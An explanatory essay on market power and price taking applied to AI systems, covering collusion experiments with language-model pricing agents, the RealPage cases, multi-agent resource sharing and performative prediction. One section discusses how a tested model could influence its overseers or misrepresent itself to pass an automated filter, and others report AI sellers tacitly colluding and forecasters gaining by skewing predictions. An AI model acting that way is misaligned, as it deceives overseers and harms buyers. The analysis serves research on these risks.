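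*Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) estimates what prices would have been between June 1998 and October 2000 if suppliers had behaved competitively. In the first two years, actual prices were near the competitive estimate in months of low demand and well above it in the high-demand summer months. Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. The paper attributes 59% of the increase to market power, and the rest to higher production costs and to profits that competitive suppliers would also have earned.

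These figures rely on a model of generation costs, and any cost the model omits would be mistaken for market power. It is harder to explain the seasonal pattern by an omitted cost, and the pattern is what we would expect if suppliers' influence depended on how much spare capacity there was. Someone looking only at market shares would have had no reason to expect it.

### Acts that others can see and answer

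The influence discussed so far is an agent's effect on the price. In a market that meets repeatedly, an agent may also have influence because other participants respond to what it does, and this influence need not shrink as the market grows.

Suppose a hundred sellers in the market with P = 120 − Q agree to produce a total of 40 units, as a monopolist would. Each makes 0.4 units and earns $24 per period, compared with $18 if they all act as price takers. A seller that breaks the agreement can earn about $31.70 for one period by making nearly twice as much. If the others notice and return to competitive output, it loses $6 in each later period, so two periods of retaliation outweigh its gain. These proportions hardly change with a million sellers. The agreement can last with any number of sellers, as long as they can all see each other's output and care enough about the future.

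Now suppose the sellers see only the price. The cheat's extra output lowers it from $80 to about $79.61. If ordinary changes in demand move the price by a few dollars between periods, nobody can tell whether cheating caused a fall of 39 cents. Sellers who retaliated after every such fall would usually be doing so for no reason.

The economist George Stigler described how firms could sustain high prices by detecting and responding to one another's price cuts. *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (Green, 1982) proved a general result that in a market with many participants, a single firm is too hard to observe for this to work unless information is extraordinarily precise. Cournot's claim that large markets are competitive therefore holds in repeated markets too, but it depends on firms being hard to observe as well as small.

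Without noise, a very large finite market can behave very differently from Aumann's continuum. In the continuum, one seller's cheating changes the total by exactly zero, so if only totals matter, nobody reacts to it and everybody takes prices as given. With a million sellers and perfect observation, somebody can always react. In *When Are Agents Negligible?*, Levine and Pesendorfer (1995) showed in a simple strategic setting that this gap arises generally and that noisy observation closes it. In the 1992 version, they specify that the total noise must disappear as the number of players grows, but not too rapidly. For example, if each of n people's actions has some independent randomness, one person's effect on the average shrinks as 1/n, while the noise in the average shrinks only as 1/√n. With ten thousand people, the noise is about a hundred times as large as the effect an observer would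 be trying to detect.

One application is the corporate takeover. Suppose a company has a million shares, each worth $10 and held by a different owner. A buyer could raise the value of each share to $20 but needs half of them, and offers $15 a share on the condition that enough owners accept. An owner who expects the bid to succeed anyway should refuse and keep a share worth $20. If everyone reasons like this, the bid fails. But suppose exactly 500,000 owners plan to accept and all of them know it. Each is then decisive, despite owning only a millionth of the company, because refusing would make the bid fail and leave them with a $10 share. So they all accept.

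A small amount of noise ruins this arrangement. If each acceptance has a 1% chance of getting lost in the post, the number that arrives varies by about 70 in either direction, and any particular acceptance has less than a 1% chance of being decisive. A shareholder should therefore refuse unless the bid was very likely to fail. *Contracting with Externalities* derives a similar result without assuming that acceptances get lost. It concludes that small shareholders stop being decisive as their numbers grow if the buyer can use only arrangements in which each shareholder has a small effect on the total sold, and if payoffs change continuously with that total.

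Noise can preserve price taking even when an observer sees each individual separately. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies one large player who can observe each of many small players. The small players still become negligible as their number grows, provided that the observations are noisy and the number of actions available to the large player stays bounded. For example, a government may observe every taxpayer imperfectly but only be able to choose between a few national tax rates. An inspector who can write a different letter to every taxpayer doesn't meet these conditions, because the number of possible combinations of letters grows with the number of taxpayers.

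### Influence that shrinks more slowly than size

In Watt's well-behaved markets, an agent with a hundredth of the weight has about a hundredth of the influence. Financial markets seem to depart from this. Traders there use a rule of thumb called the square-root law:

price impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V).

Q is the size of an order, usually one that a trader splits up and executes gradually, V is the total volume traded that day, σ is the typical size of the day's price movement, and Y is a constant of about one. An order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about a tenth of σ. An order for 0.01% is a hundred times smaller but moves the price only ten times less, by about a hundredth of σ. If σ is 2%, the two orders move the price by about 0.2% and 0.02%. If price movement were proportional to order size and the larger order still moved the price by 0.2%, the smaller one would move it by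 0.002%.

Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa tested the law in 2024 with unusually complete data, covering every trading account in all the liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Researchers had disagreed about whether the exponent is always one half or varies between markets. Sato and Kanazawa found an exponent of one half, within statistical error, both for individual stocks and for individual traders.

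The square-root law probably doesn't hold for the smallest orders. Frédéric Bucci and colleagues reported in 2019, from about eight million institutional trades in US shares, that impact is proportional to size for the smallest orders and follows the square root only above them. In that proportional range, a trader's influence shrinks as fast as its size, so an extremely small trader does become negligible. The figure for the 0.01% order could be too high if that order falls in that range. But between the smallest orders and the largest, an agent a hundred times smaller than another has much more than a hundredth of its influence.

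The impacts of separate orders cannot simply be added together. If they could, a hundred orders of 0.01% each would move the price by a full σ, whereas one order for the same total moves it by a tenth of σ. The square-root law describes the average price movement that accompanies an order of a given size, not a fixed contribution that each trader makes regardless of what the others do.

Researchers still disagree about why the exponent is one half, but small orders may affect prices partly because other traders learn from them. A modest purchase of shares may suggest that the buyer knows something, and this can raise the price. McLean, Peck and Postlewaite (2005), in *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies*, analyse this influence with a concept they call informational size. A trader with very little to sell can still affect the price because its behaviour reveals private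 information, and its share of the goods would not capture this influence.

### What "small" means for an AI system

Whether an AI system is too small to use its influence depends on what it might influence. A chatbot with 1% of a country's chatbot use has little effect on national opinion, but it might supply most of the advice received by a user who consults it about everything. If its training rewards it separately for each conversation, the relevant share is its share of that user's advice, which many competing chatbots do very little to reduce.

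The share then has to be multiplied by sensitivity, which is how strongly the outcome responds to a change in the total. In the market with P = 120 − Q, the price moves by about 1% for each 1% change in total output near the competitive equilibrium, so a seller's share alone was a good guide to its influence. A single number would be misleading for the pivotal electricity supplier, which can withdraw 3 units without affecting anyone's supply but creates a shortage if it withdraws slightly more. Sensitivity has to be measured at the time, over the whole range of changes the system could make. An AI system that supplies one of many opinions to a committee could have almost no influence on most days but decide the outcome when the committee is evenly split.

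When people can tell what a particular system did, its influence includes their responses as well as its direct effect. Those responses can be much larger than the direct effect. The seller's cheating moved the price by 39 cents but could cost it $6 in every later period. Being small restrains a system only if the direct effect and the likely responses are together too small to change which action best serves its objective. A small share doesn't guarantee this, because a small system could be the pivotal supplier of something, and it isn't required either, because people's views could barely respond to a large system.

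Oversight is the clearest case in which a system with little influence on the wider world can still have influence that matters. Suppose that a developer tests a model before deciding whether to release it. Much of the evidence about the model comes from its own outputs, so those outputs may determine close to 100% of the developer's opinion of it. That opinion may also be very sensitive, since one alarming answer could postpone the release. The testers also watch this model individually and can respond to whatever it does. Even a weak model, too small to affect any market noticeably, is therefore close to being a monopolist over what its overseers think of it.

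Small size therefore offers almost no protection against a system trying to influence an overseer who watches it closely. If the system doesn't try, the reason must be how its developers built or trained it, or that it doesn't know how to influence the overseer. Watching less closely, or deliberately adding noise to the observations, would reduce the system's influence but also make misbehaviour easier to miss.

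Some forms of oversight are more like an anonymous market. A company might run ten thousand models through an automated filter and set a single pass mark from the pooled results, so that each model has very little influence over the pass mark. But this may not keep a model honest. In a pay-as-bid auction, a bidder takes the clearing price as given and still shades its bid to suit it. A model that cannot move the pass mark could likewise misrepresent itself just enough to pass.

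## Small agents that act together

The calculations so far have treated each agent's choice as independent of the others'. In the market with P = 120 − Q, the first of a hundred sellers to account for its effect on the price raises its profit by about 0.01%. If all hundred agree to maximise their combined profit, they produce the monopolist's 40 units and each seller's profit rises by a third. That one-third increase would be the same with ten sellers or a million.

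An agreement among only some of the sellers has a smaller effect of the same kind. Suppose m of the n sellers maximise their joint profit while the rest keep their quantities fixed. In this market, the group has the same costs as one seller with a share of m/n, so the earlier formula for a single seller's gain applies to the group. Ten sellers out of a hundred gain 0.83%, and fifty gain 12.5%. Whether small size restrains such sellers therefore depends on the group's combined share.

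The sellers outside the group do even better. When fifty sellers cut their output by a quarter, the price rises to $67.50, and the other fifty earn 25% more without cutting theirs. Each member would therefore prefer to leave the cutting to others.

### How much weight a seller gives to the others

There are several ways separate sellers can come to act like a single seller. They can explicitly agree to produce less, but then somebody has to notice and punish cheating. Common ownership can have the same effect without any promises, because if the same investors hold shares in every seller, a manager who serves those investors should care how producing an extra unit affects the other sellers' profits.

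Let w be the weight that a seller puts on each dollar of another seller's profit, from 0 for independent sellers to 1 for sellers that care about all profits equally. An extra unit lowers the price by a dollar, which costs the seller q dollars on its own sales and costs each of the n − 1 others q dollars too. The seller therefore produces until

P − q − w × (n − 1) × q = n × q,

which gives a conduct parameter of

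θ = (1 + w × (n − 1))/n.

With a hundred sellers, the results are as follows.

| Weight on each other seller (w) | θ | Total output | Price | Independent sellers with about the same total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 59.7 | $60.30 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 59.4 | $60.59 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 56.9 | $63.10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 47.9 | $72.10 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | $80 | 1 |

Adding more sellers barely lowers the price. As n grows, θ approaches w instead of zero, so a million sellers with a weight of 0.1 would still charge $62.86. Economists disagree about whether the managers of real companies take their shareholders' other holdings into account. For AI agents the weight could be more explicit, because a developer can train many agents on a single combined score. Firms that predict people's behaviour might likewise steer users by acting together when none could do so alone.

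Sellers can also hand their decisions to the same software, in which case w depends on what the software maximises. A program that maximises each client's profit separately, treating the other clients' output as fixed, reproduces the Cournot result with w = 0. One that maximises the clients' combined profit sets w = 1 among them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that a developer could also sell pricing agents that happen to be good at sustaining high prices with one another. Each client might buy the agent because it is profitable, without anyone intending to collude.

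### Copies that choose alike

Suppose a hundred sellers all run copies of one model, with the same instructions and information, and the copies always choose the same output. They could still produce the competitive total of 60, because a hundred identical price takers would each choose 0.6 units. Choosing the same output therefore doesn't imply that the copies will behave like a monopolist.

Whether the copies collude depends on what each assumes the others will do when it considers changing its output. A copy at the competitive outcome might consider cutting its output from 0.6 units to 0.4. If it assumes the others will stay at 0.6, it expects its profit to fall from $18 to about $16. If it assumes they will all make the same cut, it expects its profit to rise to $24. As shown earlier, the second assumption leads any number of sellers to the monopoly output.

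Evidential decision theory, a philosophical account of rational choice, supports the second assumption. It recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken, and a copy that learns it has cut its output also learns that the others have cut theirs. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so copies that follow it would stay near 60. The formula for θ also applies here if w is the amount by which a copy expects each other copy to change its output when it changes its own by one unit. Expecting the others to match a tenth of any change has the same effect on a copy's output as caring a tenth as much about their profits as about its own.

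Copies of an agent need more than similarity to collude. They might collude if they expect their choices to move together and act on that expectation, if they care about one another's profits, or if they meet repeatedly and learn to punish undercutting.

Similarity between agents can still do damage when none of them takes it into account. Hadfield and Koh point out that mistakes by AI shoppers leave prices undistorted if each shopper is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. In our market, suppose each of a hundred price-taking sellers misjudges its best output by 10%. If the errors are independent, with some too high and some too low, they mostly cancel, leaving total output off by about 1% and the price off by about 60 cents. If all hundred run the same model and make the same error, the price is off by $6, even though none of them is trying to influence it.

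An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how far similar choices can be from joint planning. Each of 16 copies of a model had one job to run on either of two servers. Server A had recovered from a failure, but its status report still listed it as down. In one set of tests, nine jobs remained in the last round, when A could process six and B two. All nine agents saw a record of a job that had just succeeded on A.

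With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so six jobs ran and server B stood idle. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A had a two-in-three chance of success there, but was certain to succeed on B. The agents' choices matched neither of two predictions. A copy that treated its own probability as everyone's would have chosen A with a probability of about 0.74. If every agent had done so, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average, the most that independent choices can achieve. Agents that each treat the others' behaviour as fixed are in equilibrium when they choose A with a probability of 0.81, which gives an average of 7.29 completed jobs.

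Ezaki and colleagues then told two of the models that nine agents were competing, but this made no difference on average. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction about how to use it, helped two models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol went from 6 completed jobs to 7.25, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from about 5 to 7.25. When all nine agents saw the same number, Sol completed only 5.12 jobs and Gemini 5.5. The different numbers helped by making the copies less alike, so the improvement isn't evidence that any of them had started to take their joint effect into account.

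### Evidence from pricing algorithms

Most experiments on pricing algorithms involve sellers that meet many times and can respond to one another. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied sellers that used Q-learning, an algorithm that tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of each one's long-run payoff. The sellers could not communicate, yet two of them ended up with prices above the competitive level. When one undercut the other, its rival cut its price too, and both later returned to the high price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes this pattern as the signature of tacit collusion, meaning collusion without any agreement.

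The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not after only one had. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, though they should have if the software worked only by estimating demand better. Assad and colleagues could not observe adoption directly and had to infer it from abrupt changes in how stations set prices.

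Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can exploit it. Language models can set prices without such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 compete as sellers for 300 periods. In each period, each copy saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. Each was instructed to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the rival being a computer.

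The sellers consistently charged more than the competitive price, which here means the price at which neither could gain by changing its own price in a single period. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were higher when the instructions warned against actions that undermine profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The new sellers charged 1.79 on average, about 70% of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92, but they captured only about 43% of the possible increase in profit.

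Collusion can be harder with more sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used sellers based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Part of the rise from two to three sellers may only reflect a lower competitive price, which leaves more room for a markup. Differences between the sellers also weakened collusion. With two sellers, the markup fell to 10% when one pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices.

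Four sellers can sometimes collude successfully, though. Lee tested markets in which all four sellers ran the same model, using a cheap model from each of four providers. The Claude sellers (Anthropic) captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, the Gemini sellers (Google) 72%, and the DeepSeek sellers 24%. The GPT sellers (OpenAI) captured none, because they priced above the monopoly level and lost too many customers. So using the same model is not enough for successful collusion.

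Using the same model isn't necessary either. Overall, profits in mixed markets were not significantly lower than in markets with one model, although they were lower when all four sellers used different models. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. The fifty sellers outside the agreement in our market profit for the same reason.

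Sellers that choose quantities, as those in our market do, have also cooperated. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models ran firms that could each sell two goods, and they divided the market between them without communicating.

The way a company deploys a model may matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested sellers of identical goods, which Bertrand's argument predicts will be priced close to cost. Language models that were given the full price history and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. When the models instead received summaries of past results and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, competition drove prices down towards cost.

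### Strategy or a failure to learn

Researchers disagree about why these prices are high. The high prices could be part of a strategy, in which each seller avoids undercutting because it expects retaliation. They could also be an artefact of learning, if a seller would gain by undercutting but never finds that out.

An algorithm that experiments too little can settle on a high price before it has properly tested a lower one. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who suggested this explanation in 2023 and found that forcing algorithms to explore pushed prices towards the competitive level. Hadfield and Koh also describe a 2024 study by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in which AI traders learned by trial and error in a version of the Kyle model. This is a standard model of a financial market in which orders from informed traders move the price of an asset.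 In this model, trading less aggressively is like producing less in our market, because it limits the trader's effect on the price.

Dou and colleagues found that the traders learned to hold back together, even though each could infer what the others did only from noisy prices. The proposed mechanism is "over-pruning", in which a trader places a large order, loses money because of random price movements, and lowers its estimate of what large orders earn. It then stops placing them, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. An unlucky small order does less lasting harm because the trader keeps placing small orders and soon learns what they earn.

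In Green's result about large markets, noise prevented collusion by hiding cheating. Over-pruning doesn't depend on detection, so it could in principle restrain many small traders at once if they all learned in the same biased way.

The price that sellers reach depends heavily on their learning rule. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard algorithms against one another in every pairing for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm, 20 ended near the competitive price. When both sellers used UCB, which favours actions that might turn out to be good, their prices stayed close to the highest allowed.

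Language models do not learn by trial and error in the same way, and some direct evidence suggests that they reason about retaliation. Fish and colleagues reset their simulations to earlier points and replaced a seller's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller then charged about 0.04 more, in a market where the monopoly price is 0.92 above cost. When they inserted a plan to undercut rivals instead, prices fell by about the same amount. The plans therefore affect behaviour, though each intervention also erased the seller's other notes.

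The retaliation looks weak. With the instructions that produced the highest prices, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next period. The estimates imply that this response would eventually reach about 2 cents if the first seller kept its price down. Under the experiment's demand formula, undercutting would still be profitable against a response of that size. Two sellers that both charge 1.80 earn about 32.7 each per period. A seller that cuts to 1.60 earns 36.3 if the other doesn't respond, and 34.7 if the other lowers its price by a fifth as much.

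This calculation assumes that the average response to ordinary price changes also applies to a large cut, which might provoke a much harsher response. But Lee also found that Gemini sellers, once their market had settled, responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. The sellers may be avoiding price cuts because they expect a price war that their rivals would not start. That strategy would rest on a mistaken belief, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute.

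Buyers pay the same high price in either case, but the cause affects how long it is likely to last. If prices are high because sellers experiment too little, they should be vulnerable to a competitor that experiments more. A credible threat of retaliation, however, gives even a well-informed competitor a reason not to undercut.

### The RealPage cases

The main legal test of shared pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022, alleging that the software helped landlords collude. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage,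 Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right.

The federal government, which had brought its own case against RealPage, announced a settlement in November 2025. Newsday reported that RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. A judge in North Carolina has since approved the deal, according to WSOC-TV. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage may train its models on landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old. Its models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned the prices of competing users.

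The U.S. Department of Justice also restricted RealPage's use of one landlord's private data in its advice to another. This makes it harder to detect a landlord who undercuts the others, because year-old leases don't show that a neighbouring building cut its rents last week. The rule about aligned prices comes closer to limiting how much weight the software gives to other clients' profits. Neither rule stops most landlords in a city from using the same program.

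Cases against landlords continued through 2026. In July the property manager Willow Bridge agreed to settle federal claims, as Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports. In September the District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. Settlements do not establish whether the software raised rents or by how much, so answering those questions requires statistical tests.

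### When ignoring one's influence does the harm

Collusion in our market gives the sellers another $600 but costs buyers $1,000. Price taking is better overall here because it protects people outside the group. Acting together can be better when the agents themselves bear the effects of what they do.

Suppose the same equations describe a fishery. Q is the total number of days that boats spend fishing, and 120 − Q is the value in dollars of a day's catch, which falls as the boats thin out the fish. If every crew treats the catch per day as fixed, they fish for 60 days in total and earn $1,800 after costs. If they limited themselves to 40 days, they would earn $2,400. These figures are the same as in the market, but no buyers lose from the restriction if the price of fish doesn't change. A crew with one boat among a hundred has almost no reason to cut back alone, so the waste here happens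 because each crew is small.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested AI agents that had to share resources. In one set of tests, between four and sixteen researchers each had an agent with jobs to run, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs. The score was the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best achievable value. When the agents could message one another, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents scored 30% and teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents scored 12%. Without messages, the teams scored 7% and 2%. A single agent acting for all the researchers scored 64% with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5.

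These gaps are larger than the fishery's loss of a quarter, and overuse is probably only part of the explanation. In the fishery everyone fishes too much, but here many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Lower scores were also associated with spending on jobs that never finished.

Some failures involved communication. In another set of tests, agents placed group orders or bookings in which one user had a particular request. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view when it did so in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.

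The single agent also had two advantages, because it knew everybody's requests and was responsible for everybody's results. Its higher score doesn't show which mattered more. Adding a team leader to the Claude teams in the computing tests gives a better indication. The leader was an extra agent with no jobs of its own, told to rank jobs by their worth and get the most value out of the shared budget. With four or eight users, these teams outperformed the single agent, even though every user still had a separate agent. This suggests that much of the problem was that no agent had taken responsibility for the total.

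## Prediction systems as price takers

Some predictions change the thing they predict. When a concert ends and a navigation app sends everyone down the same side road, the road fills up and the trip takes longer than the app forecast. Machine-learning researchers call such predictions performative. The example comes from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on them. A performative predictor helps to produce the data it has to predict, just as a seller's output helps to determine the price it receives.

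### Fitting the data or choosing it

Let w stand for the parameters of a model (and no longer for the weight on other sellers' profits). Then write

R(w, v) = the average loss of model w on the data that appear while model v is in use.

Loss measures error, so lower is better. An operator that has been running model v can fit a new model to the data it already has by choosing the w that minimises R(w, v) while v stays fixed. This is the ex-ante optimisation that Hardt and colleagues liken to price taking. The resulting model is w_SL, where SL stands for supervised learning.

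The operator could instead minimise R(w, w), each model's loss on the data that the model itself would cause. This is the performative risk, PR(w), and minimising it is ex-post optimisation, the price setter's approach. This approach requires more information, because old data don't show how people would respond to a new model. The operator has to experiment on its users or build a model of their behaviour.

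Each approach has its own end point. A performatively stable point is a model w* that minimises R(w, w*), so it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. This condition is Demski's equation with a loss to minimise instead of a payoff to maximise. A performatively optimal point, w_PO, is a model with the lowest performative risk. In the market with P = 120 − Q, the price takers' output of 60 units corresponds to the stable point, and the monopolist's output of 40 corresponds to the optimal one.

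As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general, and stability is much easier to check. An operator can confirm that a model is stable by deploying it and checking whether refitting on the new data would change it. To confirm that the model is optimal, the operator must know how every alternative model would perform on the data that the alternative would cause. An operator can therefore know that its model is stable without knowing how much it would gain by steering.

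### A forecaster that can move the odds

Suppose an analyst publishes the probability, w, that a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. A confident forecast attracts backers and a gloomy one puts them off, so after the announcement the probability of success is

0.6 + ε(w − 0.6).

Here ε is the analyst's influence. At ε = 0 the forecast has no effect, and at ε = 1 the probability becomes whatever the analyst announces.

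The analyst wants to minimise squared error, which is (w − 1)² if the campaign succeeds and w² if it fails. When the true probability is p, the expected squared error is

(w − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (w − p)² is the penalty for announcing a probability other than the true one, p. The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the campaign is, and it is largest when p is 0.5. An analyst without influence over the campaign can reduce only the penalty, while one with influence can also make the campaign more predictable by pushing p towards 0 or 1.

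Announcing 0.6 is honest whatever the value of ε, because the probability then stays at 0.6. It is the stable point, and it always costs an expected error of 0.24. If the analyst announces something else, the expected error becomes

0.24 − 0.2ε(w − 0.6) + (1 − 2ε)(w − 0.6)².

For ε below about 0.44, the analyst's expected penalty is lowest at w = 0.6 + 0.1ε/(1 − 2ε), where it is 0.01ε²/(1 − 2ε) lower than for an honest forecast. For larger ε, the best-scoring forecast is certainty (w = 1).

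| Influence (ε) | Best-scoring forecast | Probability of success that results | Error saved, out of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6125 | 0.601 | 0.000125 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.0007 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

While the analyst's influence, ε, is small, the saving grows with the square of ε, as the reward for withholding output did in the market of equal sellers. It then grows faster, because exaggerating adds less error when the event partly follows the forecast. When ε rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, the saving rises 320-fold. At ε = 0.5, the analyst tells backers that success is certain, although one campaign in five fails.

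Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasters like this one in general. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, a forecaster that cannot influence the outcome gets its best expected score only by reporting honestly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the no-influence condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who stated that the forecaster cannot affect the event. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that without this condition, proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world.

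Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule makes the honest forecast score best in every case. If the link between forecasts and events is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the true probability. They also prove that, with squared error and two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most ε times the forecast's distance from 0.5. At ε = 0.4 our analyst announces 0.8, so the limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the gap between 0.8 and the true probability of 0.68.

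An honest forecaster may still have a large effect. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. A forecaster that treats the readers' behaviour as fixed could end up at any of these, depending on where it started. One that picks the honest forecast with the lowest expected error would rule out 60%, but would rank 10% and 90% equally, since both have an expected error of 0.09. Neither method favours the forecast that makes the bank more likely to survive.

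### How much steering can gain

Hardt and colleagues wanted a measure of influence that would work for any platform, however complicated its market. For each person, let z be that person's data now and z_w their data if the operator deployed model w. Performative power is then

P = the maximum, over all models w the operator could deploy, of the average distance between z and z_w.

(P now stands for power instead of price.) Whoever applies the definition has to choose the people, the models and the distance. For a video platform, z could be the hours a viewer spends each week on one kind of video. If the most effective change to the recommendations would alter this by two hours for the average viewer, P is 2. To measure the platform's power over people who make videos, we could instead let z describe the length and subject of their uploads.

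The definition doesn't require anyone to list the platform's competitors or decide where its market ends. Even if a regulator overlooks a competitor that viewers could easily switch to, the measured effect on viewers will reflect it. But the average can hide large effects on a few viewers. A platform that can shift one viewer in a hundred by 20 hours has the same performative power as one that can shift every viewer by 12 minutes.

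Now let L be the most that a model's loss can change per unit of change in a person's data. Hardt and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 1, that

PR(w_SL) ≤ PR(w_PO) + 4·L·P.

So a model fitted to old data does at most 4·L·P worse than the best possible steering model. The proof compares how the two models perform on the same data:

1. Every deployment leaves people's data within an average distance P of where they are now, so the data from any two deployments are at most 2P apart. Moving a fixed model from one to the other changes its loss by at most 2·L·P.
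2. Deploying w_SL may therefore raise its loss by up to 2·L·P over its loss on the old data.
3. On the old data, w_SL does at least as well as w_PO, because the operator chose it to fit those data best.
4. The loss of w_PO on the old data exceeds its loss on the data it would itself cause by at most 2·L·P. Adding the two allowances gives 4·L·P.

The analyst's case shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose the analyst covers many similar campaigns and currently announces 0.6 for each. Announcing zero would have the largest effect, making an extra fraction 0.6ε of them fail. So P is 0.6ε, L is 1, and at ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.24. This equals the analyst's entire expected error, so the theorem doesn't rule out steering that eliminates the error, although the true saving is only 0.000125. Because the honest forecast is already in use, deploying it changes nothing, and the bound can be tightened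 to L·P, which is 0.06 and still 480 times the true saving.

The bound falls in proportion to influence, whereas the analyst's actual gain falls with the square of influence. No general bound could fall with the square, because steering sometimes requires no loss of accuracy. The analyst has to sacrifice accuracy to push the odds. But suppose two versions of a recommender predict viewers equally well, and one would also make viewers slightly more predictable. Switching to that version sacrifices no accuracy, and the gain is proportional to the recommender's influence. A model with a very large number of parameters may well have many such near-ties. Reducing such a model's influence tenfold might make steering only ten times less valuable, instead of a hundred times.

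### Power without a reason to use it

Proposition 1 limits how much an operator can gain from steering, but it doesn't establish whether an operator with a lot of power will steer. A company that only fits models to old data is a price taker by design, however many users it acquires.

High power doesn't guarantee that there is anything to gain from it. Suppose the campaign's natural probability of success is 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the announced forecast moves it as before. The expected error is then 0.25 + (1 − 2ε)(w − 0.5)². For any ε below 0.5, the analyst does best by announcing 0.5, and so gains nothing from an influence of 0.4. Once ε passes 0.5, the best forecast is either 0 or 1, and the two are equally good. An observer who watched this analyst's influence grow from 0.1 to 0.49 would see honest forecasts throughout, even if the analyst had been minimising performative risk.

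Where steering does help, it can make decisions more accurate but leave other people worse off. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a model of people who can improve their scores without changing the quality the score is supposed to measure. Say a lender wants to approve applicants who are more likely than not to repay, and those are the applicants with a credit score above 600. Applicants will go to the trouble of raising their score by up to 50 points to get a loan, but this doesn't make them more likely to repay.

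A lender that uses old data to set its cutoff at 600 will also attract people who started between 550 and 600 and raised their scores. A lender that anticipates this sets the cutoff at 650. It then lends to exactly the people it wants, but everyone who started between 600 and 650 has to work to raise their score, and the lender learns nothing new from the increase. Someone who started at 600 spends as much effort as the loan is worth to them. If another lender offered nearly as good a loan, applicants would put in less effort and the cutoff would rise by less.

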